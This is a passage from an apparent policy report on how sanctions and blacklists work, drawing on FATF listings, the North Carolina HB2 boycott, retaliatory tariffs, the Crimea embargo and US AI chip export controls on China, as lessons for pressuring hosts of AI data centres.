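### How a country gets on and off the lists

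FATF has 40 recommendations, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to find out who their customers are. Roughly once a decade, a team of about five foreign experts checks how well a country follows them. According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), the team studies the country's laws and then spends about ten working days there, and at least 27 more weeks pass before FATF's members discuss the report at a plenary meeting.

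The experts rate the country's laws against each of the 40 recommendations and its results on 11 outcomes, such as whether it prosecutes launderers. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* lists the scores that lead to a review. For example, a country qualifies for review if it gets one of the two lowest ratings on 20 or more recommendations, or the lowest rating on six or more outcomes. A FATF member can also nominate a country for review because of a specific threat.

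The country normally has a year to fix the problems before FATF considers naming it in public. If it makes too little progress, FATF works out an action plan with the government, which must commit to it at a high political level. The country then goes on the grey list and, as Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) explains, reports regularly to a regional group of reviewers. Once it has completed all or nearly all of the plan, inspectors visit to check that the reforms are under way and likely to last. If they are satisfied, FATF can remove the country from the list at its next meeting. Bulgaria, for example, agreed to its plan in October 2023, and FATF judged in June 2026 that it was ready for the visit.

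The black list is for countries with more serious weaknesses, and most of these countries do not cooperate. FATF asks all governments to make their banks apply extra checks to these countries and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures such as restricting business with them. It asks for neither measure against grey-listed countries.

By October 2024, FATF had publicly named 112 countries and territories, and 85 of them had made enough reforms to leave the process, according to *Black and grey lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. That success rate of about three-quarters is not comparable to the one in three that Hufbauer and colleagues found for sanctions in general, because FATF itself decides when a country has done enough. A government also has to agree to an action plan before it joins the grey list, so the most stubborn targets end up on the black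 list instead. Iran and North Korea were still on the black list in February 2024, more than a decade after FATF first called for countermeasures against them, as KnowYourCountry's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 23 February 2024* (2024) shows.

### Why banks do most of the punishing

When FATF updates the grey list, national regulators pass the new list on to the firms they supervise. In its *Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), the Securities Commission of The Bahamas encouraged firms to consider the list when assessing risk, but noted that FATF does not call for extra checks. Many banks go further because of the cost of the checks and the potential cost of a mistake.

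Small banks make payments abroad through correspondent accounts, which they hold with larger foreign banks. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) cites a British bank's estimate that maintaining such an account typically costs at most £2,400, and that extra checks can add £7,000 to £20,000. Suppose a London bank earns £5,000 a year from a small bank's account, for a profit of £2,600. If the small bank's country is added to the grey list and the extra checks cost £7,000, the London bank loses £4,400 a year. It will probably close the account, even if it has no reason to suspect the small bank.

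Skipping the checks is risky too. US regulators' fines for breaches of money-laundering and sanctions rules peaked at about $15 billion in 2014, including $8.9 billion for the French bank BNP Paribas. The extra checks can also become a legal duty in some places, because the European Union and the United Kingdom draw on FATF's lists for their own lists of high-risk countries (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025).

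The political scientist Julia Morse calls this process market enforcement in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). Her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), describes how foreign banks cut their lending to a listed country, whose own banks then lobby the government for the laws that FATF wants. These domestic bankers resemble the neighbours in Levinson's account of collective sanctions, since they are much better placed than foreigners to influence lawmakers.

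The grey list may not change banks' behaviour much. Large banks consult dozens of country lists and buy detailed data on individual customers from specialist firms, so a list that gives everyone in Kenya or Vietnam the same label may add little to what the banks know.

### How much money listed countries lose

Researchers have tried to settle this with data on payments, lending and investment. Besides the estimates by Morse and by Collin and colleagues, the main ones come from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), and from Lagarda and Verastegui of the Inter-American Development Bank.

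| Study | Data | Estimated effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues | Monthly payments between bank customers, 2004 to mid-2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received, no consistent change in payments sent |
| Morse | Cross-border bank lending to 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015 | 15–16% less lending |
| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows to 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of them listed, 2000–2017 | Inflows lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
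| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank payments and capital inflows in up to 86 countries, 45 of them listed, 2000–2024 | Inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, Kida and Paetzold's estimate would mean about $1.9 billion less foreign capital in each affected quarter. Many other things also affect capital flows, such as US interest rates and a country's credit rating, so Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 variables, many of them combinations of others. They used a machine-learning method called lasso to discard those that predicted neither capital flows nor listing, then estimated the effect of listing while holding the rest constant. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 4.6% to 10.5% of quarterly GDP.

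That estimate is probably too high. Quarters around a listing made up only about 0.7% of the observations, and the result depends on how many quarters count as affected. The estimate is 4.8% of GDP when the window covers one quarter on either side of the listing, and 8.2% when it covers four. A wider window also includes more quarters before the announcement, when investors may already have been leaving because of the problems that led to the listing.

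Lagarda and Verastegui handled this better by also looking for a sudden drop when FATF published its decision. They found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4% of quarterly GDP, which slow-moving economic trouble would not easily explain. They suggest that many banks use automated systems that change a country's risk rating only when FATF publishes its list. They estimated the combined effect on inflows and outflows over a full year at about 1% of GDP. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70% of the loss, perhaps because banks close correspondent accounts faster than they reopen them.

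Other research has found little or no effect. A 2009 study by Robert Kudrle, described in Kida and Paetzold's review, found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens. Morse's result also depends heavily on the sample, which included only 10 listed countries because of missing data. With 47 listed countries and 88 that FATF never listed, the estimated drop in bank lending shrinks to between 2 and 3% and is no longer statistically significant. A newer method, applied to listings up to 2020, also shows no statistically significant effect on bank lending, investment or World Bank aid. But its confidence interval for bank lending runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, so it is as compatible with Morse's result as with no effect.

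Grey-listing probably reduces the flow of foreign money into a typical emerging economy, though by less than the IMF working paper suggests. The effect on rich countries seems smaller. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that bank inflows fell by 2.1% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 0.9% in advanced ones.

The threat of a listing can work even if the loss is small, as long as governments believe it will be large. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes governments that cited the feared losses to weaken domestic opposition to new laws, and businesses that cited them to press their governments. None of the estimates above include countries that reform early to avoid a listing.

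### Nauru and its shell banks

Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, had nearly run out of phosphate, its main export, by the 1990s. To earn money, it sold bank licences to foreigners. About 400 of these banks had no offices or staff on the island. In 1999 a senior official at Russia's central bank said that $70 billion had gone from Russia to Nauru's banks in 1998. That was nearly as much as Russia earned from all its exports of goods that year, so the true figure was probably lower, but the banks were clearly handling far more money than the island's economy could explain.

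Several large banks, including Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York, stopped dollar transfers to Nauru in late 1999, before FATF had listed any country. In June 2000 FATF put Nauru and 14 others on its first blacklist. Nauru passed a law against money laundering in August 2001 but kept its shell banks, and in December FATF called for countermeasures. A year later the US Treasury named Nauru a "primary money laundering concern", a first step towards cutting the country off from American banks. Nauru abolished its shell banks by law in 2003. FATF withdrew the countermeasures in October 2004 and took Nauru off the list a year later.

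Complying was unusually easy for Nauru. The government had to cancel bank licences, and outsiders could check whether it had done so. It lost the fees, but hardly anyone on the island worked for the banks. Nauru also had new income from Australia, which had begun paying it in 2001 to hold asylum seekers.

The list alone probably did not produce this result. Most listed countries never face a threat like the one the US Treasury made against Nauru. In October 2001, Congress also barred American banks from holding accounts for shell banks from any country. A Nauru licence therefore lost much of its value, and customers could not easily get around the ban by buying a licence elsewhere. Sanctioning Nauru would have done much less if they could have moved to another host.

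### The United Arab Emirates on the grey list

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had far more to lose than Nauru, because banking, property and the gold trade are central to its economy. FATF's evaluators reported in 2020 that the UAE had improved its laws but prosecuted few launderers, especially in Dubai. FATF put it on the grey list in March 2022. The action plan called for the UAE to prosecute more cases, request evidence from foreign countries more often, get businesses such as property agents and gold dealers to report more suspicious deals, and act more strongly against sanctions evasion.

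The UAE began to respond before FATF listed it. In 2021 it created a central office to coordinate its work against money laundering and set up specialised courts. While it was on the list, it gave its financial intelligence unit more resources, stepped up inspections and imposed larger fines. FATF removed it in February 2024, less than two years after listing it.

Many critics thought this was too soon. In April 2024 the European Parliament blocked a plan to take the UAE off the EU's own list of high-risk countries, where it stayed until 2025. In May 2024 *Dubai Unlocked*, an investigation by a group of news organisations based on leaked property records, showed that alleged criminals and people under sanctions owned homes in the city. The same month, the Swiss charity Swissaid estimated that 405 tonnes of smuggled African gold had reached the UAE in 2022. South Africa had also complained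 in 2023 when a UAE court refused to extradite two of the Gupta brothers, businessmen facing South African charges of fraud and money laundering.

Much of this evidence predates the reforms or comes from their first year, so it cannot show that the reforms failed. But it does show that a country could satisfy FATF while large amounts of suspect wealth remained there. FATF had asked for better supervision and more prosecutions, which a government can deliver without driving away the wealthy foreigners who buy its property.

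Foreign investors did not obviously punish the UAE for being on the grey list. The UN's trade agency, UNCTAD, put foreign direct investment at about $23 billion in 2022 and $31 billion in 2023, and the country was on the list for nearly all of that time. High oil prices and money leaving Russia after the invasion of Ukraine may have hidden a loss, but the loss cannot have been very large. The government probably complied more because it feared that a longer stay on the list might damage Dubai's standing as a financial centre than because of what it had already lost. The UAE's ruling families and their business partners own much of that centre, so the people at risk were part of the winning coalition. The same concern for access to foreign partners later mattered for the country's AI chips.

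### Laws without enforcement

A common objection is that FATF teaches governments to pass laws and then ignore them. There is good evidence that FATF gets governments to pass laws. Morse compared listed and unlisted countries and found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with FATF's directive to make money laundering a crime.

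Enforcement is much weaker. Nershi describes leaked records showing that Swiss bankers at HSBC had helped clients hide about €181 billion from tax authorities, and experiments in which banks failed to screen customers properly. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed some 3,700 firms that set up companies for a fee, in about 180 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification. Firms in classic tax havens, the usual targets of blacklists, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

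FATF has tried to deal with this problem by rating results as well as laws, and its current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, gives results more weight. This probably makes it harder to comply only on paper, though a government could still raise its number of prosecutions by charging small offenders. Nobody has shown convincingly that the lists have reduced money laundering. Its total volume is unknown, and Lagarda and Verastegui caution that a fall in recorded bank transfers is not evidence of less crime. Some of the money may have moved to cash couriers or cryptocurrency.

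A government that wanted to please the sender of an AI sanction could similarly pass a law requiring data centres to know their customers, but hire too few inspectors to enforce it.

### Powerful countries that stay off the lists

Large financial centres seldom appear on the lists. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* found only three Global North countries on either list in 2025: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

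Under its rules, FATF counts how many weaknesses a country has, and takes little account of how much dirty money passes through each one. The United States is the clearest example. In 2016 FATF gave it the lowest rating for company ownership, because people could set up American companies without telling the authorities who owned them. But it did well on most of the other recommendations, so it was never close to the threshold. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the rating in 2024. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement.

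FATF has listed some influential countries. Turkey and South Africa, both members of FATF and the G20, each spent over two years on its grey list. *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025), from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, reports that South Africa and Nigeria left the list in October 2025. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) shows 22 countries and territories on the list in June 2026, including Kuwait and Monaco.

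In October 2024 FATF (2024) also changed its listing criteria to prioritize its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. It no longer prioritizes the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk, and it expects the change could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists. This answers part of the criticism but does not solve the enforcement problem. If FATF listed the United States, the market penalty would hardly work because foreign banks could not stop using dollars.

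### What made compliance possible

Hosts that wanted to comply could find out what FATF expected, because the thresholds are public and each action plan sets out what the government has to do. This also helps reformers inside the government, who can point to a specific missing law or an understaffed regulator. Nauru's case was simpler still, because compliance depended only on whether the shell banks existed.

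Governments could also expect FATF to delist them if they complied, whereas Iraq could not expect the United States to lift its sanctions in return for compliance. Dozens of countries have completed their plans and left the grey list. However, banks bring back only part of the business they withdrew from these countries, and FATF cannot order them to return.

The market penalty is politically easier for the sender because no parliament has to vote for it and no government has to start a trade dispute with the host. But banks respond to FATF partly because they need access to dollars and fear American regulators, so much of the pressure comes from US law. A public list of countries with unsafe data centres would not have the same force unless chip suppliers, lenders or insurers also had something to lose by ignoring it. Any certification scheme for AI would face the same problem.

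## Sanctions aimed at one region of a country

FATF lists whole countries, but data centres tend to cluster in a few regions. Northern Virginia has more data centre capacity than most countries, and many of Malaysia's sites are in one southern state, Johor. A sender could penalise only such a region. That would hurt fewer bystanders, but it might also miss the people who make the relevant decisions. A state or province often controls land and building permits, but the national government negotiates with foreign powers, and a company board, perhaps on another continent, decides where the company's computing work runs.

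### The boycott of North Carolina

In March 2016, after the city of Charlotte banned discrimination against gay and transgender people, North Carolina's legislature passed HB2, which barred cities from adopting such bans. The law also required people in many public buildings to use the restroom that matched the sex on their birth certificate. North Carolina was an unusually good target for regional pressure because the state had passed the law itself and could repeal it.

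PayPal cancelled a 400-job site in Charlotte, and Deutsche Bank dropped a plan for 250 jobs. The National Basketball Association moved its All-Star game out of Charlotte, as Fortune (2017) reported, and Bruce Springsteen cancelled a concert. That September the NCAA, which governs American college sports, moved several championship games out of the state, according to Axios' *What Georgia can learn from North Carolina about corporate backlash* (2021).

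Dalesio and Drew (2017), in *AP Exclusive*, added up the losses from projects and events that had left North Carolina because of the law, and estimated more than 2,900 lost jobs and $3.76 billion in lost business by the end of 2028. PayPal accounted for $2.66 billion of this, based on the state's forecast of what its site would contribute. That forecast was probably too high. WFAE, a Charlotte public radio station, reported that PayPal's payroll there would have been around $20 million a year, while the state expected the site to contribute more than $200 million. Replacing the PayPal forecast with a dozen years of payroll would reduce the total to about $1.3 billion. However, Dalesio and Drew left out companies that had quietly ruled out North Carolina and future conventions that never booked.

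Even the higher total is only roughly 0.06% a year of the state's economy of about $500 billion. The economist John Connaughton called it a "rounding error" in The Washington Times (2017). A state economist later found no visible effect on output, though he cautioned that the law had been in force for only 12 months, which was too short to show one. Most large companies already operating in North Carolina took no public action against the law. Most of those that withdrew had not yet built anything there, so they lost little by leaving.

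### Whether the boycott caused the repeal

The legislature did not give in quickly. Governor Pat McCrory, who had signed HB2, lost re-election in November 2016 by about 10,000 votes, while Donald Trump, also a Republican, carried the state comfortably. HB2 probably lost McCrory votes, but so did an unpopular toll-road contract near Charlotte. An attempt to repeal the law failed in December.

On 23 March 2017 the NCAA told North Carolina that it was about to choose sites for events through 2022, and that the state risked losing all of those events unless it repealed HB2, according to Campbell Law Observer's *North Carolina General Assembly repeals controversial HB2*. A week later both chambers passed a compromise. The new law removed the rule on who could use which restroom, but kept cities from regulating private employers and public accommodations until December 2020, according to Athletic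 Business' *North Carolina Governor Signs 'Bathroom Bill' Rollback* (2017). The NCAA called the law "far from perfect" but lifted its boycott over the objections of gay-rights groups, The Washington Times reported.

The timing suggests that the boycott mattered, particularly the NCAA's part in it. Roy Cooper, the Democrat who had beaten McCrory, said that Republican leaders might not have agreed to any change without it. His statement is not conclusive on its own, because he had always opposed HB2 and had a political interest in stressing its costs. But the NCAA's notice gave a date and a clear way to avoid the loss, and an earlier year of bad publicity had not been enough to bring about a change. If the boycott contributed substantially, this partial concession would narrowly count as a success under Hufbauer and colleagues' scoring method.

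Threats had worked faster elsewhere. Fortune credits threatened boycotts with stopping similar bills in Arizona and Georgia, where the governors vetoed them. Indiana's legislature amended its law about a week after passing it. A study of only the boycotts that companies carried out would include North Carolina but omit Arizona and Georgia, which is the bias Drezner warned about.

The boycott did not stop North Carolina from passing other laws that the same companies might have opposed. In August 2023 the legislature overrode Cooper's vetoes of three laws on transgender youth, and Schoenbaum and Robertson of the Associated Press found that businesses mostly stayed out of the debate. Axios' *North Carolina Republicans have moved on from HB2's fallout* (2023) linked the legislators' confidence partly to this silence and noted that other Republican states were passing similar laws. By 2026 more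 than half of the states had restricted gender-affirming care for minors, according to Axios' *How HB2's legacy reshaped N.C. and modern culture fights* (2026). A company avoiding all of these states would have had few places to go. The number of states cannot explain all of the silence, though, because the laws also differed from HB2 and some were more popular.

### California's travel ban

California used a much weaker measure against the same kind of law. From 2017 it barred its agencies and public universities from paying for travel to states whose laws it judged discriminatory. The list grew from four states to 26, according to Courthouse News' *California bill would lift travel ban for state workers*. The ban evidently deterred few states, though nobody can say how many more would have passed such laws without it.

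The ban mostly burdened Californians. According to Koseff, in *End state travel ban*, academic researchers and student athletes at California State University used private donations to get around it. The university and its faculty union both backed repeal, as did Equality California, a leading gay-rights organisation. Toni Atkins, the state senator who wrote the repeal bill, said that the ban had unintentionally further isolated gay and transgender people in the listed states. She wanted to pay for advertising there instead. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2023, he said that it would help California's message reach the places that most needed it (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom Signs Legislation 9.13.23*, 2023).

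The ban looks more successful if its purpose was to keep California's money out of states whose laws it disliked. *The Political Economy of Corporate Exit*, a 2018 essay, distinguishes companies that leave a state to impose a cost on it from companies that leave to avoid complicity in its laws. A sender with the second aim succeeds as soon as it withdraws, whatever the target does. California also gave North Carolina less incentive to compromise than the NCAA did, because it kept the state on its list after the partial repeal.

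### Retaliatory tariffs on Trump's voters

North Carolina was penalised for a law it had made itself. In 2018, foreign governments targeted states over a national policy, President Trump's tariffs on imported steel, aluminium and Chinese goods. Kentucky and Iowa could not repeal those tariffs, but their voters and senators might influence Trump, who could. The European Union put a tariff on Harley-Davidson motorcycles, made in the home state of the Speaker of the House, and both the EU and China put tariffs on bourbon, from the home state of the Senate majority leader. A Mexican trade official said openly that his government picked states where it could create "the right political incentives", according to *Firing Back at Trump in the Trade War*.

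In *Tariffs and Politics*, Fetzer and Schwarz (2020) tested whether these choices were part of a pattern. They calculated how much of each county's exports the retaliation affected, then compared the actual product lists with simulated ones that covered a similar amount of trade. The real tariffs fell disproportionately on areas that had swung to Trump in 2016. They did not fall in the same way on areas that had swung to other Republicans in elections held that day, so a general preference for hitting farm states or Republicans does not easily explain the result. The EU targeted Trump's areas while limiting the damage to its own economy. China could have targeted them just as precisely with less harm to its own economy, but it taxed goods for which the United States was its main supplier.

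Sanctions may put less electoral pressure on a politician when they target the areas most loyal to him. *Did Trump's Trade War Impact the 2018 Election?* (Blanchard, Bown and Chor, 2019) found that Republican candidates for the House of Representatives lost votes in counties more exposed to retaliatory tariffs, mainly in competitive counties that Trump had narrowly lost in 2016. But the tariffs fell most heavily on counties where Republicans could lose votes with the least risk of losing seats. The average retaliatory tariff shock was about $125 per worker in counties where Trump had won 40 to 50% of the vote, and $216 where he had won more than 60%.

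Blanchard and colleagues still estimated that a net ten of the 40 House seats Republicans lost in 2018 were lost because of the trade war. They found that voters did not noticeably reward the party in counties that Trump's own tariffs protected. Li, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Trump, China, and the Republicans*, found instead that counties heavily exposed to Trump's China tariffs gave Republican candidates more support in the same election.

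In *Help for the Heartland?*, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026) followed 722 local labour markets for longer. At average exposure, retaliation lowered the share of people in work by about 0.07 percentage points through 2019. By 2023 the estimate had shrunk to 0.014 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The US government paid farmers more than $23 billion in compensation. The payments were poorly matched to the damage and offset only a small part of the lost employment on average, but areas that received more moved towards Trump.

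Autor and colleagues also found that retaliation barely hurt Trump in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. It lowered his share of the two-party vote by an estimated 0.07 percentage points, while his own tariffs raised it by 0.81. The areas his tariffs protected had not gained jobs, and their residents did not report higher incomes than people elsewhere. Autor and colleagues think voters there, especially in places that had lost factories to Chinese competition, rewarded Trump for confronting China.

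These results conflict less than they seem to. One set covers House races a few months after the first tariffs, when farmers had lost sales and most of the compensation had not arrived. The other covers presidential races with Trump as a candidate, after people had time to adjust. Autor and colleagues also count the tariffs added in 2019 and use finer industry categories, and they point out that Blanchard and colleagues' estimate weakens with similar changes. Blanchard and colleagues report that their main result survives finer categories, so the difference in elections probably matters more. It seems likely that retaliation cost Republicans votes in 2018 and that this effect had largely worn off by 2020.

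Lost votes would have been of little use to the senders unless the losses changed trade policy. Tariffs between the United States and China changed little from early 2020 until Trump returned to office in 2025. Mexico and Canada did better. In April 2019 Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa, whose pork and soybean farmers the retaliation had hit, warned that Trump's new North American trade deal would fail in Congress unless he lifted the metal tariffs on both countries. Trump lifted them in May. Grassley chaired the Senate committee responsible for trade, so pressure on a region had reached someone who could block a deal the president wanted. But Canada and Mexico were also reluctant to ratify the deal with the tariffs in place, so the retaliation may have contributed only a little to Trump's decision.

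### The embargo on Crimea

Russian troops seized Crimea from Ukraine in early 2014, and Russia annexed it in March after a referendum held under Russian control. The EU banned imports from the peninsula that June. In December the United States banned new investment in Crimea and nearly all trade with it, while the EU banned European investment and tourism services there. Visa and Mastercard stopped serving Crimean banks, and American technology companies closed local accounts.

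The governments that imposed the sanctions wanted the annexation reversed, but Crimeans could not do that. President Vladimir Putin had decided on the annexation, and Russian law soon made public calls to reverse it punishable by up to five years in prison. Many residents may not have wanted it reversed. In an April 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center, 88% of respondents in Crimea said that Ukraine should recognise the referendum, though they may not have spoken freely to interviewers under a new occupation. The embargo added to the grievances that supporters of the annexation held against the West, without giving opponents a safe way to act.

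Putin could also compensate the region cheaply. Crimea had about 2.3 million people, less than 2% of Russia's population. Paying each of them $1,000 a year would have cost every other Russian about $16 a year. In practice, federal money covered roughly two-thirds of the regional budget in the years after the annexation, and Russia spent several billion dollars on a bridge to the peninsula.

The embargo was also hard to enforce because there was no customs border between Crimea and Russia. In 2017, four gas turbines that the German company Siemens had sold for a power station in southern Russia turned up in Crimea. Siemens said its contracts forbade this and sued unsuccessfully to get the turbines back. They were installed in two new power stations, which opened about a year late. A sender that banned AI chip exports to one region would find enforcement even harder, because one truck can carry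 hundreds of chips, while each of these turbines weighed well over 100 tonnes.

Western governments meant the embargo partly as a refusal to recognise the annexation of Crimea, and did not expect it alone to return the peninsula to Ukraine. It made holding Crimea more expensive but failed as coercion, and ordinary Crimeans could probably have done little to change that.

### When the operator is based elsewhere

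A coalition might sanction a province because a foreign cloud company uses a data centre there for training that breaks agreed safety limits. The province would have no law to repeal, because the company's managers chose the training run. It could try to close the site, but the company could then move the work elsewhere. Similarly, when PayPal cancelled its Charlotte site, it spread the 400 jobs over its existing offices.

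It helped the North Carolina boycott that the companies applying the pressure could leave, while the legislature had to stay and deal with the losses. In the data centre case, the company whose conduct the coalition wants to change can leave, and the province's residents are left with the penalty. If the coalition demanded that a particular training run stop, the residents' position would be closest to that of the Crimeans, because someone outside the region would make the decision. In a democracy they would have more options than the Crimeans, because their representatives could press the national government, as Grassley pressed Trump, to act against the company. But the government might prefer to compensate the province, as Washington did with American farmers, particularly if the province were small.

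A company can move smaller jobs much faster than a very large training run, which needs many chips connected at one site and enough electricity to power them. The company may have no other site with both to spare, so a regional sanction could delay the run even if it did not change anyone's mind.

The comparison with North Carolina fits better if the coalition asks for something the province controls, such as making customer records and inspections a condition of permits for new data centres. Companies would have a reason to accept this condition because delays are expensive, but they could also build in the next province if it required less. Voxpro, a customer-support company that refused to set up in North Carolina, hired its workers in Georgia instead.

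## US chip controls on China from 2022 to 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to any buyer in China since October 2022. China has a customs border, unlike Crimea, where Siemens could not keep its turbines out because nothing separated the peninsula from Russia's customs territory. But Chinese customs officers have no duty to enforce American rules. China is also large and technically capable, and by the end of 2026 it had had four years to adapt.

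### From the A100 to the H200

BIS announced the first rules on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both its arithmetic performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, and BIS would normally refuse the licence. Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the world's AI chips, slowed the data links on its A100 and H100 and sold the slower versions to China as the A800 and H800.

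In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H800 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, far above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s before the 2023 rules and about 1.5 million H20s before BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025.

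In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to more chipmaking tools and to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. It also added 140 companies to the Entity List.

The Trump administration then loosened the chip rules. It allowed sales of the H20 to China again in July 2025, and in December Trump approved sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed H200 applications case by case. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China cannot exceed half of those to US customers, buyers must disclose who will use the chips remotely, and every chip must pass through a US laboratory so that the government can collect a 25% tariff. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

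On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A day earlier, the US government had tightened its rules for other countries whose data centres serve Chinese customers.

### What Beijing conceded

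The US government wanted to stop China from using advanced chips for its military and for surveillance of its own population. It also objected to military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the military. BIS never offered to lift the controls if China gave up that policy, and China kept it. No leading Chinese AI company has announced that it would turn away military or police customers in return for chips. The controls have not visibly coerced China or its companies into changing their behavior on these larger issues.

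Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not cover chips, and BIS tightened its chip controls about two weeks later.

China did give way on a much narrower demand, to let American officials visit companies and check how they were using controlled goods. In October 2022 BIS warned that if a foreign government delayed a visit for 60 days, BIS would put the company on a list of unverified buyers, and after another 60 days it could move the company to the Entity List. China's commerce ministry had long held up these visits, but it then allowed enough of them for BIS to take about 25 Chinese companies off the unverified list that December.

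China gave up little by complying, the warning came with a deadline, and BIS provided the relief it had promised. The request is the closest thing in the China case to asking a host to admit inspectors to a data centre, but it was easier to meet, because an inspector can check whether a machine is where its buyer claims but can't see what someone is training on it.

### The H200s that Beijing kept out

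The US relaxed its control on Nvidia's H200 chip after the control had not slowed China's push for chip independence. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that officials in Washington hoped access to the chip would slow it. Chinese companies wanted the H200, and by the spring of 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared ten of them, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. They held back after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

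Beijing had two likely motives. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and Tang and Tran cite reports that regulators sometimes approved imports only if the buyer also bought domestic chips, under a "70:30" ratio. It also reportedly feared that H200s could have hidden vulnerabilities, since each one had to pass through US territory for the tariff.

The first H200 deliveries came in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

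An H200 has about the same arithmetic performance as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong were equal to roughly two-thirds of what Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, was expected to produce in 2026. Offering to lift a sanction gives the target little incentive when it is refusing the goods. The refusal also makes it harder to judge how well the controls deny China chips, because Beijing itself has caused part of the country's chip shortage since the second half of 2025.

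### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published one of the most detailed chip counts in early 2026. It converted every chip into H100 equivalents, based on peak 8-bit performance, and added up the totals from each source.

| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
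| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

China's total, including rented chips, was about 14% of an estimated 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated what Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same number. Without the rented chips, China's share falls to about 9%, close to the 10% that Epoch AI later derived from customs and production data. The 9% and 10% figures are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI.

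How much computing power the controls have denied China depends on how much it would have had without them. Nvidia's sales give a rough indication. In late 2023, the company said that sales to China and a few smaller destinations of products that now needed a licence had been making up 20 to 25% of its data centre revenue. If China had kept a similar share, it might now have about twice as much computing power as it does. But American cloud companies have increased their spending enormously since then, so China's share would probably have fallen somewhat even without the controls.

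China also has difficulty concentrating its chips in one place. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. For the largest training runs, this gap may matter more than the national totals.

### Smuggled chips

The best-known estimate of chip smuggling in 2024 comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China that year, with a median of about 140,000. Smuggled chips made up an estimated 1% to 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of about 10%.

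CNAS started from known cases and modelled two kinds of chip-smuggling scheme. In one, shell companies buy small lots of chips from resellers and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company in a third country that orders chips in large volumes and re-exports some of them. CNAS gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies, a range of plausible values and repeated the calculation many times, drawing values at random from those ranges.

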